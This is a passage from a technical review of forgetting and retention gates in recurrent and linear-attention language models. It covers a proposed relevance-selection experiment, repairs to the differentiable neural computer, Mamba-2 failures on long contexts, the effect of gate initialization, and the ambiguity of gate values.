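Park and Yang (2026), in *When Less Memory Helps*, came close to such a test. They gave recurrent language models a list of short fictional biographies and announced beforehand whom the question would concern. The announcement had little effect on most models except RWKV-7, a recurrent model with a separate retention factor for each channel and a targeted erase. Telling the largest version of RWKV-7 to remember a person raised its recall of that person by 46 percentage points. But telling it to ignore the person also raised recall, by 35 points, so roughly three quarters of the effect came from just mentioning the name.

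Fine-tuning made the announcement much more effective. With 256 biographies, recall of the announced person rose from 8% to 97% in RWKV-7. An instruction to ignore someone still improved recall of that person, by 9 points in RWKV-7 and 58 in Gated DeltaNet. Park and Yang did not measure whether the fine-tuned models changed what they wrote to memory or only how they read it.

They also trained a small RWKV-7 from scratch on lists of random key-value pairs, announcing one key before each list. With 1,024 pairs, the model recalled the announced pair 95% of the time and other pairs 7.5% of the time. When they took the first layer's state from just after the announcement and copied it into a run with no announcement, recall was restored. The first layer apparently stores the announced key, and later layers use it to decide what to keep. This is strong evidence of selective storage, but the announced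 key is the only one that appears twice before the question, so a rule to keep whatever matches an earlier token would be enough to produce these results.

The proposed design below combines parts of these studies, none of which ran it in full. Every run opens with either "The question will concern John, not Mary" or "The question will concern Mary, not John". Half the runs use a version with the names in the opposite order, such as "Not Mary but John will be the subject of the question". Every opening therefore names each person once, so mention alone can't favour either. The story that follows is word for word the same whichever person the opening announces.

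| Rival explanation | How the design controls for it |
|---|---|
| Recency | John's sentence and Mary's are equally far from the question on average |
| Type | Both sentences state a person's location in the same form |
| Novelty | Both names and both places have appeared equally often before |
| Position | Each sentence comes early, in the middle and late equally often |

The main comparison is between two runs with the same story, where John's sentence matters in only one. The sentence has the same wording, age and position in both, so none of the rival rules predicts a difference. The balancing in the table also makes it fair to compare John's sentence with Mary's within a run.

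The story has to contain more than the memory can hold. Park and Yang found that announcing a key improved recall by 77 percentage points in a small model with 128 pairs, but hardly at all in a model four times as wide, which could store most of the pairs anyway. An experimenter should therefore vary the length of the story and the size of the memory. Training should use reliable announcements, the test should use new names, and each model should be trained several times. In a small share of test runs, the question should be about the person who was not announced, to measure what the memory discarded.

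In each run, the experimenter records the write strengths and retention factors at every step and measures recall. The experimenter then swaps the gate values between runs, as Yarden and colleagues did between flagged and unflagged prompts. If the two openings have the same number of tokens, every gate value from the run announcing John has an exact counterpart in the run announcing Mary. The experimenter copies the gate values across, changes as little else as possible, and asks about John.

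Suppose the model recalls John's location in 90% of runs that announce John and 30% of runs that announce Mary. If copying the gates from the John runs into the Mary runs raises the 30% to 75%, the gates account for (75 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 75%, of the difference. As a control, the experimenter could copy gates from a run that announces Mary with the names in the other order, which should leave recall unchanged. Keys and values in the upper layers may also depend on the announcement, so the experimenter has to swap them separately. In a hybrid model, the experimenter also has to stop the attention layers from attending to the story.

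| Gates at John's sentence | Recall of John's location | Effect of swapping the gates | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in both runs | Same in both runs | None | No sign of relevance-driven control, provided that the memory was full and the model understood the announcement |
| Same in both runs | Better when announced | None | The model selects through its keys, values or reads |
| Different | Same in both runs | None | The gates respond to the task, but this doesn't affect recall |
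| Different | Better when announced | None | The gates change along with the selection but don't cause it |
| Different | Better when announced | Recall follows the gates | The gates keep or discard the item according to the task |

The last row would be good evidence of relevance-driven control, but that control might be narrow, because the model might only have learned to keep sentences containing the name that the opening marks as the target. A harder test would indicate what will be needed without naming anyone, for example by saying that the question will be about whoever owns the dog, and would use descriptions that never appeared in training. The pretrained RWKV-7 would probably fail this test, since giving it a person's initials or decade of birth did not improve recall. After fine-tuning, initials improved recall by 20 to 36 percentage points, so some models may be able to learn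 more than exact matching.

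## Repairing a memory to test a diagnosis of its faults

A researcher who suspects a fault in a network's design can test the diagnosis by repairing the fault. The researcher inspects the activations, identifies the fault, changes only the part blamed for it and retrains the network. Experiments that hold a gate open or swap a memory's contents, by contrast, leave the design unchanged. If the diagnosis is right, the repaired network should do better on tasks that depend on that part, and the activations that looked wrong should now look right. Better scores alone are weaker evidence, because a change can help for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

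Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, used this method on the 2016 differentiable neural computer. They diagnosed three faults and devised an independent repair for each, which let them train networks with different combinations of repairs.

### Freed cells that look-up can still find

The free gate lowers a cell's usage counter but doesn't erase its contents. Look-up by key doesn't use the counter, so it can still find an item the network has supposedly forgotten.

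This causes trouble when a network has to copy one list after another. To find the start of a list, the network can write a tag into the first cell and later search for it. After copying the first list, the network frees the cells, but the old tag remains. When it looks for the start of the second list, two cells match the key equally well. Each gets half the weight, so the network reads the average of an old vector and a new one.

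The repair multiplies the contents of each cell by the factor $\psi_t$ that already lowers its usage counter:

$$M_t(i) = \psi_t(i)\, M_{t-1}(i) \odot \left[\mathbf{1} - w_t(i)\, e_t\right] + w_t(i)\, v_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the write weighting, $e_t$ the erase vector and $v_t$ the new content. The factor is close to 0 for a cell that the network has just read and freed, so freeing a cell now also clears its contents.

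Csordás and Schmidhuber tested this on sequences of 2 to 14 lists, each with up to eight vectors. The memory had 16 cells, so the longest sequences contained seven times as many vectors as it could hold. The original network failed, and its output was especially blurred after about 50 steps. A network that wiped cells and sharpened links (the third repair) copied the lists without error.

They suggested that wiping lets the network use a similar tag for every list, while the original has to learn a different tag for each, which works only for short sequences. But they admitted that this was "difficult to prove", because people can't easily interpret the keys or the vectors that the network writes. An experimenter could partly test the explanation without interpreting them, by comparing the keys that one network emits at the start of successive lists. If the explanation is right, those keys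 should be nearly identical in the repaired network and different in the original.

It is also uncertain how wiping prevents the confusion. The look-up score is the cosine similarity, which depends on a vector's direction but not its length. If $\psi$ is 0.01, the old tag shrinks to 1% of its length but keeps its direction. Its score falls only because programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Csordás and Schmidhuber argued that free gates come so close to 1 that this constant dominates the denominator. With a constant of one millionth, a key and original cell of length 1, and a $\psi$ of 0.01, a perfect match would still score 0.9999. The old cell would keep half the weight but add almost nothing to the read, so the network would get the right vector at half strength.

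The name of a control is a hypothesis about what it does. Before the repair, an open free gate showed that the cell was available for reuse, but not that its contents were gone. Reading the equations is enough to catch the mistake of assuming that freeing a cell erases it. For other controls, only an experiment can show whether the trained network uses them as their names suggest.

### Look-up that compares too much

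The second fault is in how the network searches. A key usually contains only part of the stored item, such as a person's name, and the network uses it to retrieve the rest, such as the person's location. But the cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole cell, so the unknown part also affects the score.

Suppose each cell holds a name in its first two numbers and a location in its last two. John's name is (1, 0), and the key is (1, 0, 0, 0).

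| Cell | Contents | Score with whole cell | Score with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | (1, 0, 2, 2) | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Joan | (0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0) | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Joan's cell scores highest in the ordinary comparison because the numbers for her location are small. With a key strength of 10, it would receive 88% of the weight. Even when the right cell scores highest, large retrieved parts push all the scores towards zero, which flattens the weighting.

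In the repair, the controller emits a mask $m_t$ that multiplies both the key and every cell before the comparison:

$$\text{score}(i) = \cos\left(k_t \odot m_t,\; M(i) \odot m_t\right)$$

The table uses the mask (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1), which raises the weight on John's cell to 97%. The last two values are 0.1 rather than 0 because Csordás and Schmidhuber set 0.1 as the minimum. A mask value of 0 would block the gradients, and training was slower when they allowed it.

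Masking was tested on associative recall, a task from 2014 in which a model sees a list of items, then sees one of them again and must output the item that followed it in the list. Each version of the model was trained 12 times, and the two best versions both used masks.

Better evidence for the diagnosis comes from a task in which the network stored pairs of half-words. It had to retrieve the second half of each pair from the first, and then the first half from the second. When the direction of the search switched, the mask changed to emphasise nearly the opposite set of positions. The network had therefore learned to adjust the mask to the query, which a fixed division into keys and values would not allow.

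### Links that blur with repeated use

The third fault affects the temporal links, which let the network step through cells in the order it wrote them. Writes are rarely confined to one cell, so each write adds some noise to the link matrix. Following several links in a row compounds the noise. If each step puts 80% of the weight on the right cell and scatters the rest, about 17% is still on the right cell after eight steps.

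The repair raises the link distribution $d$ to a power $s$, which the controller chooses, and rescales it to sum to 1:

$$S(d, s)_i = \frac{d_i^{\,s}}{\sum_j d_j^{\,s}}$$

With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and a power of 3, the largest weight becomes 0.996. The noise remains in the link matrix, but it no longer accumulates from one step to the next.

Here the activations changed along with the scores. Csordás and Schmidhuber gave the same input to two trained networks, both with wiped cells but only one with sharpened links. Without sharpening, the forward links were blurred across cells, and the blur got worse over time. The read mode showed that this network hardly used the links and instead looked cells up by key. With sharpening, the links peaked near 1 until the end of each list, and the network used them for every list.

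The first network copied the list without relying on the links, probably because they were too blurred to be useful. Csordás and Schmidhuber suggested that it was looking up each cell by a learned counter. A control can therefore go unused because it is faulty, even if it would help with the task. The comparison involves one example from each of two separately trained networks, so some of the difference could come from chance in training.

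### Question answering, and a repair that hurt

The most demanding test was bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories. The table gives the average error over the tasks, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Version | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Original design | 16.9% ± 5.2 |
| Wiping and sharpening | 15.3% ± 3.5 |
| Masking, wiping and sharpening | 11.0% ± 3.8 |
| Masking and sharpening | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
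| Masking and wiping | 9.5% ± 1.6 |

The best version's error was 43% lower, in relative terms, than the 16.7% that Graves and colleagues reported in 2016. Masking seems to account for most of this improvement, because the only repaired version without it did little better than the original. Adding wiping to masking and sharpening raised the error slightly, from 10.5% to 11.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The table therefore doesn't support Csordás and Schmidhuber's statement that wiping, like masking, helped in every experiment. The result suggests that the fault wiping was meant to fix, though plain in the equations, did little harm on these tasks.

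Adding sharpening to the best version raised the bAbI error from 9.5% to 11.0%, and sharpening also slowed learning on associative recall. The proposed explanation for bAbI is that many irrelevant words separate the clues, so stepping through the story in order helps little. That would explain why sharpening didn't help, but not why it hurt, since the network could set its read mode to ignore the links.

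The sharpening formula may have side effects. In the original design, a cell with no recorded successor has no forward links, so it adds nothing to a read that follows them. Csordás and Schmidhuber used a stabilised formula, in which rescaling an empty set of links spreads the weight evenly over the whole memory, and the network has to learn to avoid such reads. Csordás and Schmidhuber recommended treating sharpening as an option to try on each task, and left the cause of the harm to later work.

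### Separate gates for erasing and writing

Designers of linear-attention memories now make similar diagnoses. Gated DeltaNet-2, published in May 2026, replaces the single write strength of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention with an erase gate $b_t$, which has one value per key channel, and a write gate $w_t$, which has one value per value channel:

$$S_t = \left(I - k_t (b_t \odot k_t)^{\top}\right) D_t S_{t-1} + k_t (w_t \odot v_t)^{\top}$$

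$D_t$ holds the retention factors. Suppose that the value 3 is stored under a key of length 1, that 5 arrives with the same key, and that nothing decays. With both gates fully open, the memory returns 5. Erasing without writing leaves 0, and writing without erasing gives 8. The older designs cannot produce 0 or 8, because their single number moves the memory between 3 and 5.

To test whether the separation itself helps, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a version that computes both gates but replaces each with their average. This is the only difference, and the number of parameters is the same. All three models in the table have 1.3 billion parameters.

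| Test | Kimi Delta Attention | Equal gates | Separate gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one planted item, hardest version, 2,000 tokens | 63.2% | 85.2% | 89.8% |
| Finding one item among similar ones, 4,000 tokens | 28.0% | 35.1% | 37.8% |
| Average of six document-recall tasks | 28.7% | 29.5% | 29.9% |

Separate gates did best on every test, but equal gates achieved 70% to 83% of the same improvement over Kimi Delta Attention. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving each channel its own value rather than from separating erasing from writing. These results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

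Hatamizadeh and colleagues did not report any values of the learned gates. They describe the write gate as "admission control", but they don't show what it admits or whether the erase gate opens when stored content is out of date. They show that the new controls improve performance, but it is still a hypothesis that the gates do what their names suggest.

In *FG²-GDN*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related design that gives each channel its own write strength. They recorded these strengths on 1,408 tokens of unseen text. The 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.04 and 0.96, so the network used nearly the whole range. But one gate still controlled both erasing and writing in the version they measured, so the results can't show whether erase and write strengths would diverge if separate gates controlled them.

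The layer in *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first erases in one learned direction and then writes in another, so it can clear an old item while storing a new one elsewhere. In heads that otherwise kept at least 90% of their content per step, the extra erase gate was about three times as strong as the ordinary correction at the write key. When the researchers replaced the learned erase direction with a random one, each erasure disturbed the current read more than twice as much.

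The learned erasures therefore tend to leave intact what the model is currently reading. This doesn't show that they remove stale items, because erasing an empty part of the memory wouldn't disturb the read either. Li and colleagues found that Kimi Delta Attention was better at returning older values from their original keys, and they concluded that the extra eraser doesn't improve recall in general.

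### Switching off the repair after training

A repaired network may perform better even if the repaired part hardly matters after training. Gupta, Das and Gupta (2026) tested for this in *The Query Knows What to Forget*, where they modified Gated DeltaNet-2. They argued that unwanted content reaches a read through the query, while the key determines what the layer erases. Their repair adds a component derived from the query to the erase direction. As a control, they trained networks with a fixed random direction in place of the query.

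The table gives accuracy at finding a planted item in about 16,000 tokens, eight times the training length.

| Version | First training run | Second training run |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 21.8% | 21.2% |
| With a random erase direction added | 22.0% | 47.0% |
| With the query-derived direction added | 39.8% | 59.8% |

The repair helped in both runs, but in the second, a random direction produced two thirds of the gain. Without that control, the second run would have seemed to support the diagnosis much more strongly than it does.

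Gupta and colleagues then switched off the added component in the trained networks, leaving all other parameters unchanged. The first network's accuracy fell only from 41.8% to 41.4%. The second network's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 55.0%, and rose to 73.0% when the component was doubled instead, so this network did use the repair. But even with the component off, both networks were much more accurate than the unrepaired design, which suggests that the repair helped mainly by changing what the rest of the network learned.

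The same check would suit the differentiable neural computer. An experimenter could take a network trained with wiping, turn off the wiping during a test, and have it copy a long series of lists. If old tags cause the failure, the network should begin to mix vectors from earlier lists into its output, and its look-up weights should split between cells with old tags and cells with new ones. The experimenter could observe both effects without interpreting the keys.

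## Training experiments on when a network learns to forget

All the repairs described so far changed a network's design. Researchers can also keep the design and change the training by varying the length of the texts, the number of steps, each gate's starting value, or what the memory holds at the first token. These experiments show what makes gradient descent produce forgetting.

### When forgetting lowers the error

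Gradient descent moves a gate only if the move lowers the error on the training texts. Keeping old content raises the error through interference between items with similar keys. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, calculated the size of this effect for a simplified memory. It stores items under random keys of $d$ numbers, each with a label of +1 or −1, and has to return the label of one item. With no decay and $n$ other items in the memory, the error rate is about

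$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{d/n}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For keys of 128 numbers, this gives:

| Other items stored | Error rate without decay |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% |
| 128 | 16% |
| 1,024 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 45% |

Guessing is right 50% of the time. With 16 other items, forgetting could lower the error by at most 0.2 percentage points, so training provides almost no gradient towards it. With a thousand other items, decay improves the recall of recent items by weakening all the others, and the memory loses the older ones. The pressure to forget therefore depends on how many items the training texts contain relative to the size of the memory, and it can arise even if every item is equally relevant.

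### Why long retention is slow to learn

A gate may also forget because training has not yet managed to bring it close to 1. Ohno, Kanai and Ida (2022), in *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed a single forget gate that has to preserve a number over many steps. The gate's value is $f = \varphi(z)$, where $z$ is its input and $\varphi$ is usually the sigmoid function. Gradient descent changes $z$ by an amount proportional to the slope of $\varphi$, and the resulting change in $f$ is proportional to that slope again. With $L$ for the error and $s$ for training time,

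$$\frac{df}{ds} = -\varphi'(z)^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

The sigmoid's slope is $f(1-f)$, so near 1 the gate's speed falls with the square of its distance from 1. If the task requires perfect retention, that distance shrinks only in proportion to $1/s$. The half-life then grows in proportion to training time, and a gate that took 1,000 updates to reach a half-life of 69 steps needs roughly 10,000 to reach 693. (This holds for plain gradient descent. Optimisers that enlarge small gradients may soften the effect.)

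Ohno and colleagues proved that a function that flattens faster works better, although the obvious remedy is one that flattens more slowly. Their "fast gate" applies the sigmoid to $\sinh(z)$ instead of $z$. A gate's speed at a given output is proportional to the square of the function's slope there. The sigmoid reaches 0.99 at an input of 4.6, where its slope is about 0.01. The fast gate reaches 0.99 at an input of 2.2, where its slope is 0.047, so it moves about 22 times as fast at that output.

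LSTMs with the fast gate learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 5,000 steps sooner than LSTMs with other gate functions, and they developed much longer time scales. On ordinary text the fast gate made little difference, with a perplexity of 60.09 compared with 60.22 for the sigmoid.

On the adding task, Ohno and colleagues also started some sigmoid gates with time scales spread evenly between 1 and 5,000 steps, and training did not change those time scales at all. The trained values therefore reflected the experimenters' choice of starting values rather than the task, as they did with the extreme gates that Lu and colleagues tested.

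### Mamba-2 models that keep too much

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, found that the released Mamba-2 models forget too little, even if long retention is hard to learn. They hid a five-digit passkey in filler text that repeated the same few sentences, and asked for it at the end. All but the smallest model had near-perfect accuracy within 8,000 tokens, but accuracy was poor or zero at every model size beyond 16,000 tokens.

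The models failed to recall even very recent passkeys. Too much forgetting can't explain this, because a decaying memory would lose old passkeys and keep new ones. Earlier text was interfering with the recall of later text.

Chen and colleagues then multiplied all the retention factors since the first token. In layer 38 of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads still retained more than 0.997 of that token's content after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, the content would take about 1.9 million tokens to halve. The published plot covers eight of the model's 1,536 heads, but the paper reports similar heads in other layers.

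Next, they forced the model to forget, without any retraining. One method multiplied every retention factor by 0.9999 and every write by 0.75. A factor of 0.9999 looks negligible, but it limits the half-life to about 6,900 tokens. The other method subtracted what remained of an older state,

$$h_t^{(r)} = h_t - \left(\prod_{j=t-r+1}^{t}\alpha_j\right) h_{t-r}$$

which leaves only what the last $r$ tokens wrote. Both methods reduced the rise in prediction error on long texts, although the first made predictions on short texts worse. They remove content by age alone, so their success shows that old content did harm but not which items the model should have discarded.

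Chen and colleagues found that training itself weakened forgetting. They trained a 370-million-parameter model from scratch on 512-token sequences and tested it at intervals. Early in training, it could find passkeys in texts longer than 512 tokens. With more training, its accuracy rose on short texts and fell on long ones. The training error counts only predictions within the first 512 tokens, where keeping more information helps, so training did not favor preserving the ability to forget.

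They also looked for the shortest training length at which a model learns to forget. They trained models of several sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, then gave each model prompts of a million tokens. A model passed if its error never exceeded twice the largest error within its training length. The minimum length grew linearly with the size of the state:

$$T_{\text{forget}} = 5.172\,N - 4.469$$

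with $T_{\text{forget}}$ in thousands of tokens and $N$ in millions of stored numbers. For the 370-million-parameter model, whose state has 12.9 million numbers, this gives about 62,000 tokens. Each additional token of training length covers roughly 193 numbers of state. The fit is very close, but it rests on a handful of models and gives a negative length for the smallest state tested, so it is unsafe to extrapolate. Chen and colleagues concluded that a state too large for its training texts lets a model predict well without learning to forget.

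The pass mark measures prediction error rather than forgetting. A model could pass because its gates discard old content, or because its other parameters compensate for that content when the model reads the memory.

With enough further training, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from contexts of 256,000 tokens, about four times the length at which it learned to forget. To do this, it must have kept the passkey in memory through a long stretch of filler. A preference for novelty would be enough to explain this apparent selection by relevance, because the filler repeats endlessly and the passkey is new.

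Later work shows that Mamba can avoid the collapse. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) trained models that generate text in blocks on sequences of 1,024 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. The Mamba version declined gradually, finding 76% of passkeys at 2,000 tokens and 22% at 16,000. The version with ordinary attention found 12% at 2,000 tokens and none at 16,000.

### States the model never met in training

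In July 2025, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu proposed a different explanation, the unexplored states hypothesis, in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. A recurrent model's prediction depends on the current token and the state. Tokens late in a text are much like earlier ones, but the state may differ from earlier states. In training, the model always starts from an empty memory and reads a fixed number of tokens, so it is trained only on the states that arise in that span. On a longer text, the state moves outside this range, where the model has not been trained to work.

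To test this, they trained the released Mamba-2 models for 100 more steps, about 0.02% of the original training, still on short sequences but starting from non-empty memories.

| Starting state | Prediction on texts of up to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Random noise, with the same variance everywhere | Slightly better in the 370-million-parameter model, no help in two larger ones |
| Random noise, matched to the mean and variance of each head's final states | Much better in the 370- and 780-million-parameter models, still failing in the 1.3-billion one |
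| The final state from an unrelated text | Stable in all the models |
| The final state from the previous chunk of the same text | Stable in all the models |

The method worked better when the starting states were closer to real ones, as the hypothesis predicts. With 500 steps, models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens remained stable on sequences of up to 128,000.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much the early part of a text affects a late prediction. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, compares the model's next-token probabilities given the whole text with those given only the recent part. If the probabilities for three possible words are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with the whole text and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with the recent part, the measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.2. In the released 1.3-billion-parameter model, the first tokens of an 8,192-token text strongly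 influenced the prediction at the end. After training in which the model started from the final state of another text, distant tokens had much less influence.

The retrained models did better on questions whose supporting facts lay far apart, so they had not simply learned to ignore everything beyond a fixed distance. In a separate experiment, a small Mamba-2 was trained from scratch to copy strings of 50 to 100 tokens. It then copied strings of 300 tokens with 47% accuracy when training had used passed-on states and 27% when it had not.

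Chen and colleagues give the training length of the released Mamba-2 models as 8,000 tokens, but Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give it as 2,048. Gu is one of Mamba-2's designers. If the lower figure is right, the models still had near-perfect recall at 8,000 tokens, far beyond their training length, and the point of collapse is less closely tied to training length than *Stuffed Mamba* suggests.

### What would separate the two explanations

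Both papers attribute the fault to training sequences that are too short, and both report that larger models need longer ones. Both also report that further training can make the fault worse. In a test by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 began to fail on long texts only after about 13 billion training tokens.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model fails on a long text because the text holds more information than the state can store and the model has never learned to discard any of it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu instead attribute the failure to the model reaching states it did not encounter in training, and they treat long training sequences as only one way to expose it to those states.

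Some of the evidence in *Stuffed Mamba* fits the second explanation better. Chen and colleagues fed a model a text consisting only of line breaks, and the contents of some heads grew sharply once the text exceeded the training length. Such a text contains almost nothing to remember, so too much information can't be the cause. But a head that adds the same vector thousands of times and hardly decays will drift far from any state it had in training. The passkey filler is nearly as repetitive.

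Their test of forced forgetting also included LongMamba, an older method that divides the signal controlling both decay and writing by a constant. Halving this signal moves a retention factor of 0.98 to about 0.99 and halves each write. The model then keeps old content for longer, yet its predictions on long texts improved. This is awkward for the claim that too much retention was the culprit. It makes sense if the trouble is an unfamiliar state, because the memory now changes about half as fast and stays longer within its usual range. (Halving the signal did not help with passkeys, where accuracy was near zero.)

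However, training from varied states may itself teach a model to forget. Neither noise nor content left over from an unrelated text is useful, so a model that clears them sooner will predict better. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that a retrained model's state stopped growing beyond the training length. Mamba-2 has no delta rule to correct what it has stored, so if its state stays the same size while new tokens arrive, it is probably losing old content about as fast as it gains new content.

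The two explanations therefore seem to describe successive parts of one failure. Retention factors near 1 let the state drift, and the drift does harm because the rest of the network never learned to read such a state. However, Chen and colleagues report that models trained below the minimum length failed, even though they used almost the same remedy by default, starting each training sequence from the final state of the previous one in chains of 12. If the default applied to those runs, training on such states was not enough to prevent the failure. The tests also differed in length, with Chen and colleagues measuring prediction error on prompts of a million tokens and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu measuring it only up to 128,000.

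To help determine whether a model learns to forget, an experimenter could freeze the parameters that compute the gates and train the rest of the network from varied states. If the model became stable on long texts while its retention factors stayed the same, it would have learned to cope with old content rather than discard it. If it became stable only when the gates could change, and retention fell, it would have learned to forget. The experimenter would have to record the gates in both cases, because changes in lower layers can alter the inputs to a frozen gate. Another test would keep the training length at 2,048 and enlarge the state. The linear law predicts that large states will fail however varied the starting states are, whereas the unexplored states hypothesis predicts that they will not.

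### Starting values that decide what a network learns

The starting value of a gate can also determine which solution training finds. Tong and colleagues showed this in September 2026 with tasks that a network can partly solve without its memory. In the simplest version, each of 32 items has a usual label, but the list in each example has a 10% chance of showing the opposite label, and the network has to give the label shown. A network that memorises the usual labels in its parameters is right 90% of the time, but to do better it has to read the answer from the list.

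Both solutions improve from the first step of training, and the one that improves faster dominates early. If $a$ is the share of an item's content that survives until the question, reading from the list wins when $a$ is above roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-2\epsilon}{P}}$$

where $P$ is the number of items and $\epsilon$ is the chance of a changed label. Here the threshold is about 0.16. For an item four steps before the question, a retention factor of 0.63 is enough to reach it. For an item 100 steps back, the factor has to be about 0.98.

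A network that starts below the threshold memorises first. In theory it eventually learns to read the list, but the time this takes grows quickly with how far back the item is. With a retention factor of 0.9, moving the item from 50 steps back to 100 makes learning take about 100 times as long.

Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in a 24-layer Mamba-2 that read up to 512 key-value pairs and answered questions about the first tenth of them. Memorising the usual values would give 43% accuracy. With Mamba-2's default starting values, the model was still only memorising after 100,000 steps. Models that started with slower decay learned to read the list and reached near-perfect accuracy. These models had the same architecture and amount of memory, so a full memory does not explain the default model's failure, though it could easily be mistaken for the cause.

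Models that started with faster decay did better than those that started with slower decay when the questions concerned the last tenth of the list and the lists were longer than in training, because they retained fewer old items to interfere with recent ones.

The gates mostly stayed near their starting values. In a task that required choosing logical rules from a list, training for 200,000 steps moved the median half-life from about 206 tokens to 218 in one model, from 12 to 10 in another and from 1.9 to 2.1 in a third. The largest change was in a fourth model, where it fell from about 15,000 tokens to 8,300. All these models trained on the same task, so the large differences between their gates reflect the starting values the experimenters chose rather than what the task required.

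The effect was smaller in a language model. Tong and colleagues changed the decay rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter Mamba model after its main training, then fine-tuned it to choose software tools from a list. Models with slower decay were moderately more accurate and less often called tools that were not on the list. The lists put the most relevant tool first, an order that favours slow decay.

### Which retention factors suit ordinary text

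Qin, Shen and Zhong (2025), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention*, compared decay designs in language models with up to 1.45 billion parameters. They kept the rest of the architecture the same and trained each model on about 10 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. Mamba-2's design performed best among the existing ones and had median retention factors around 0.8 in most layers, while LightNet's performed worst and had factors close to 1. Qin and colleagues concluded that medians near 0.8 work best.

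A factor of 0.8 halves stored content in about three tokens, which seems very short for a language model. However, the median doesn't show how long the slowest heads keep content, and those heads may provide the long-term memory. The designs also differ in ways other than their medians. One design with fixed factors very close to 1 did about as well as some designs whose factors respond to the input.

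At the largest size, with one retention factor per head, the fixed design had a prediction loss of 2.552, while three designs with input-dependent factors scored 2.529, 2.541 and 2.550 (lower is better). A fixed factor stays the same whether or not a token is relevant, so most of decay's benefit for predicting ordinary text doesn't require selective forgetting. Qin and colleagues concluded that the range of the factors matters more than whether they depend on the input.

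The starting value also affected the trained gates in experiments by Qin and colleagues, who initialized a simple gate at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99. After training, the median gate value in most layers was below the starting value, but higher starting values led to higher final medians. Starting at 0.99 gave the best results, although the differences were small.

These findings don't contradict the advantage of slow decay in reading from a list, because the two studies measured different abilities. Lindqvist and Orvieto found in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* that ordinary text rarely rewards recall. Memories with forget gates also learn recall more slowly. A retention factor that suits next-word prediction may therefore work poorly for recall.

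### Reading a gate together with its training

The same gate value can have several causes, and an observer can't tell them apart from a recording of the trained network alone. The observer also needs to know the length of the training sequences, the size of the state, the gate's starting value and how long training lasted.

| Observation | Possible cause in training | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|---|
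| The gate keeps almost everything | Old content never raised the error, because the training texts were too short | Retrain on texts that overfill the memory |
| The gate discards old items | The memory was too full to keep them | Retrain with a larger memory on the same texts |
| The gate discards almost everything | Predicting the next word mostly requires recent words | Retrain on a task that needs distant items |
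| The gate is close to its starting value | The gradient was too small to move it | Retrain from several starting values |

A model can fail to recall an item even when its memory has room for it. In the phonebook experiment by Yarden and colleagues, the model often failed even though the prompt named the target first. Amplifying the gates at the ten digits of the right phone number made accuracy nearly perfect, and weakening the same gates brought it close to zero. The state therefore had room for the number, but the gates distinguished it from the others only in layers after the ones that mattered most.

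Training conditions also limit what the John and Mary test can show. The training stories have to overfill the memory, as the test stories do. Otherwise the model can keep both sentences without increasing its loss, and gradient descent doesn't push the gates to depend on the announcement. The experimenter would also have to train from several starting values before concluding that the gates can't learn to select by relevance.

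## What the equations alone allow and forbid an interpreter to conclude

A gate value can have several causes in training. It can also have several meanings, because different sets of gate values can produce identical outputs under a memory's equations. An interpreter can derive these ambiguities, and some limits on what a gate can respond to, from the equations before recording anything from a trained network.

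### Different gate values, same outputs

A linear-attention memory without the delta rule writes two items with a strength of 1 each and has a retention factor of 0.5. The first item loses half its strength when the second arrives, so a query that fully matches both keys reads the items with effective weights of 0.5 and 1. Another memory never decays, but produces the same effective weights because it writes the second item twice as strongly as the first and halves what it reads.

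| | Retention factor | Write strengths | Scale of the second read | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory with decay | 0.5 | 1, then 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Memory without decay | 1 | 1, then 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |

An observer who looked only at the gates would conclude that the first memory forgets half its content at each step and the second forgets nothing, but the outputs of the two memories are indistinguishable.

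The same trade is possible at every step. Choose any positive numbers $c_t$ and multiply the state $S_t$ by them. The outputs stay the same if the retention factor $\alpha_t$, the write strength $\beta_t$ and the read change to match:

$$\alpha'_t = \frac{c_t}{c_{t-1}}\,\alpha_t, \qquad \beta'_t = c_t\,\beta_t, \qquad o_t = \frac{1}{c_t}\,S_t'^{\top} q_t$$

The write contributes a factor of $c_i$ to the effective weight of input $i$, the retention factors contribute $c_t/c_i$, and the read contributes $1/c_t$. These factors cancel, so the effective weight is the same in every version, although the write, retention and read values differ.

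Practical limits rule out many of these versions. To imitate a steady retention factor of 0.5 without decay, a memory would have to double its write strength at every step, reaching about a million after 20 steps, and most gates can't exceed 1. But some versions stay within these limits. For example, a memory with a retention factor of 1 and two writes of 0.5 gives the same outputs as one with a retention factor of 0.5 and writes of 1 and then 0.5, if the second memory halves its first read.

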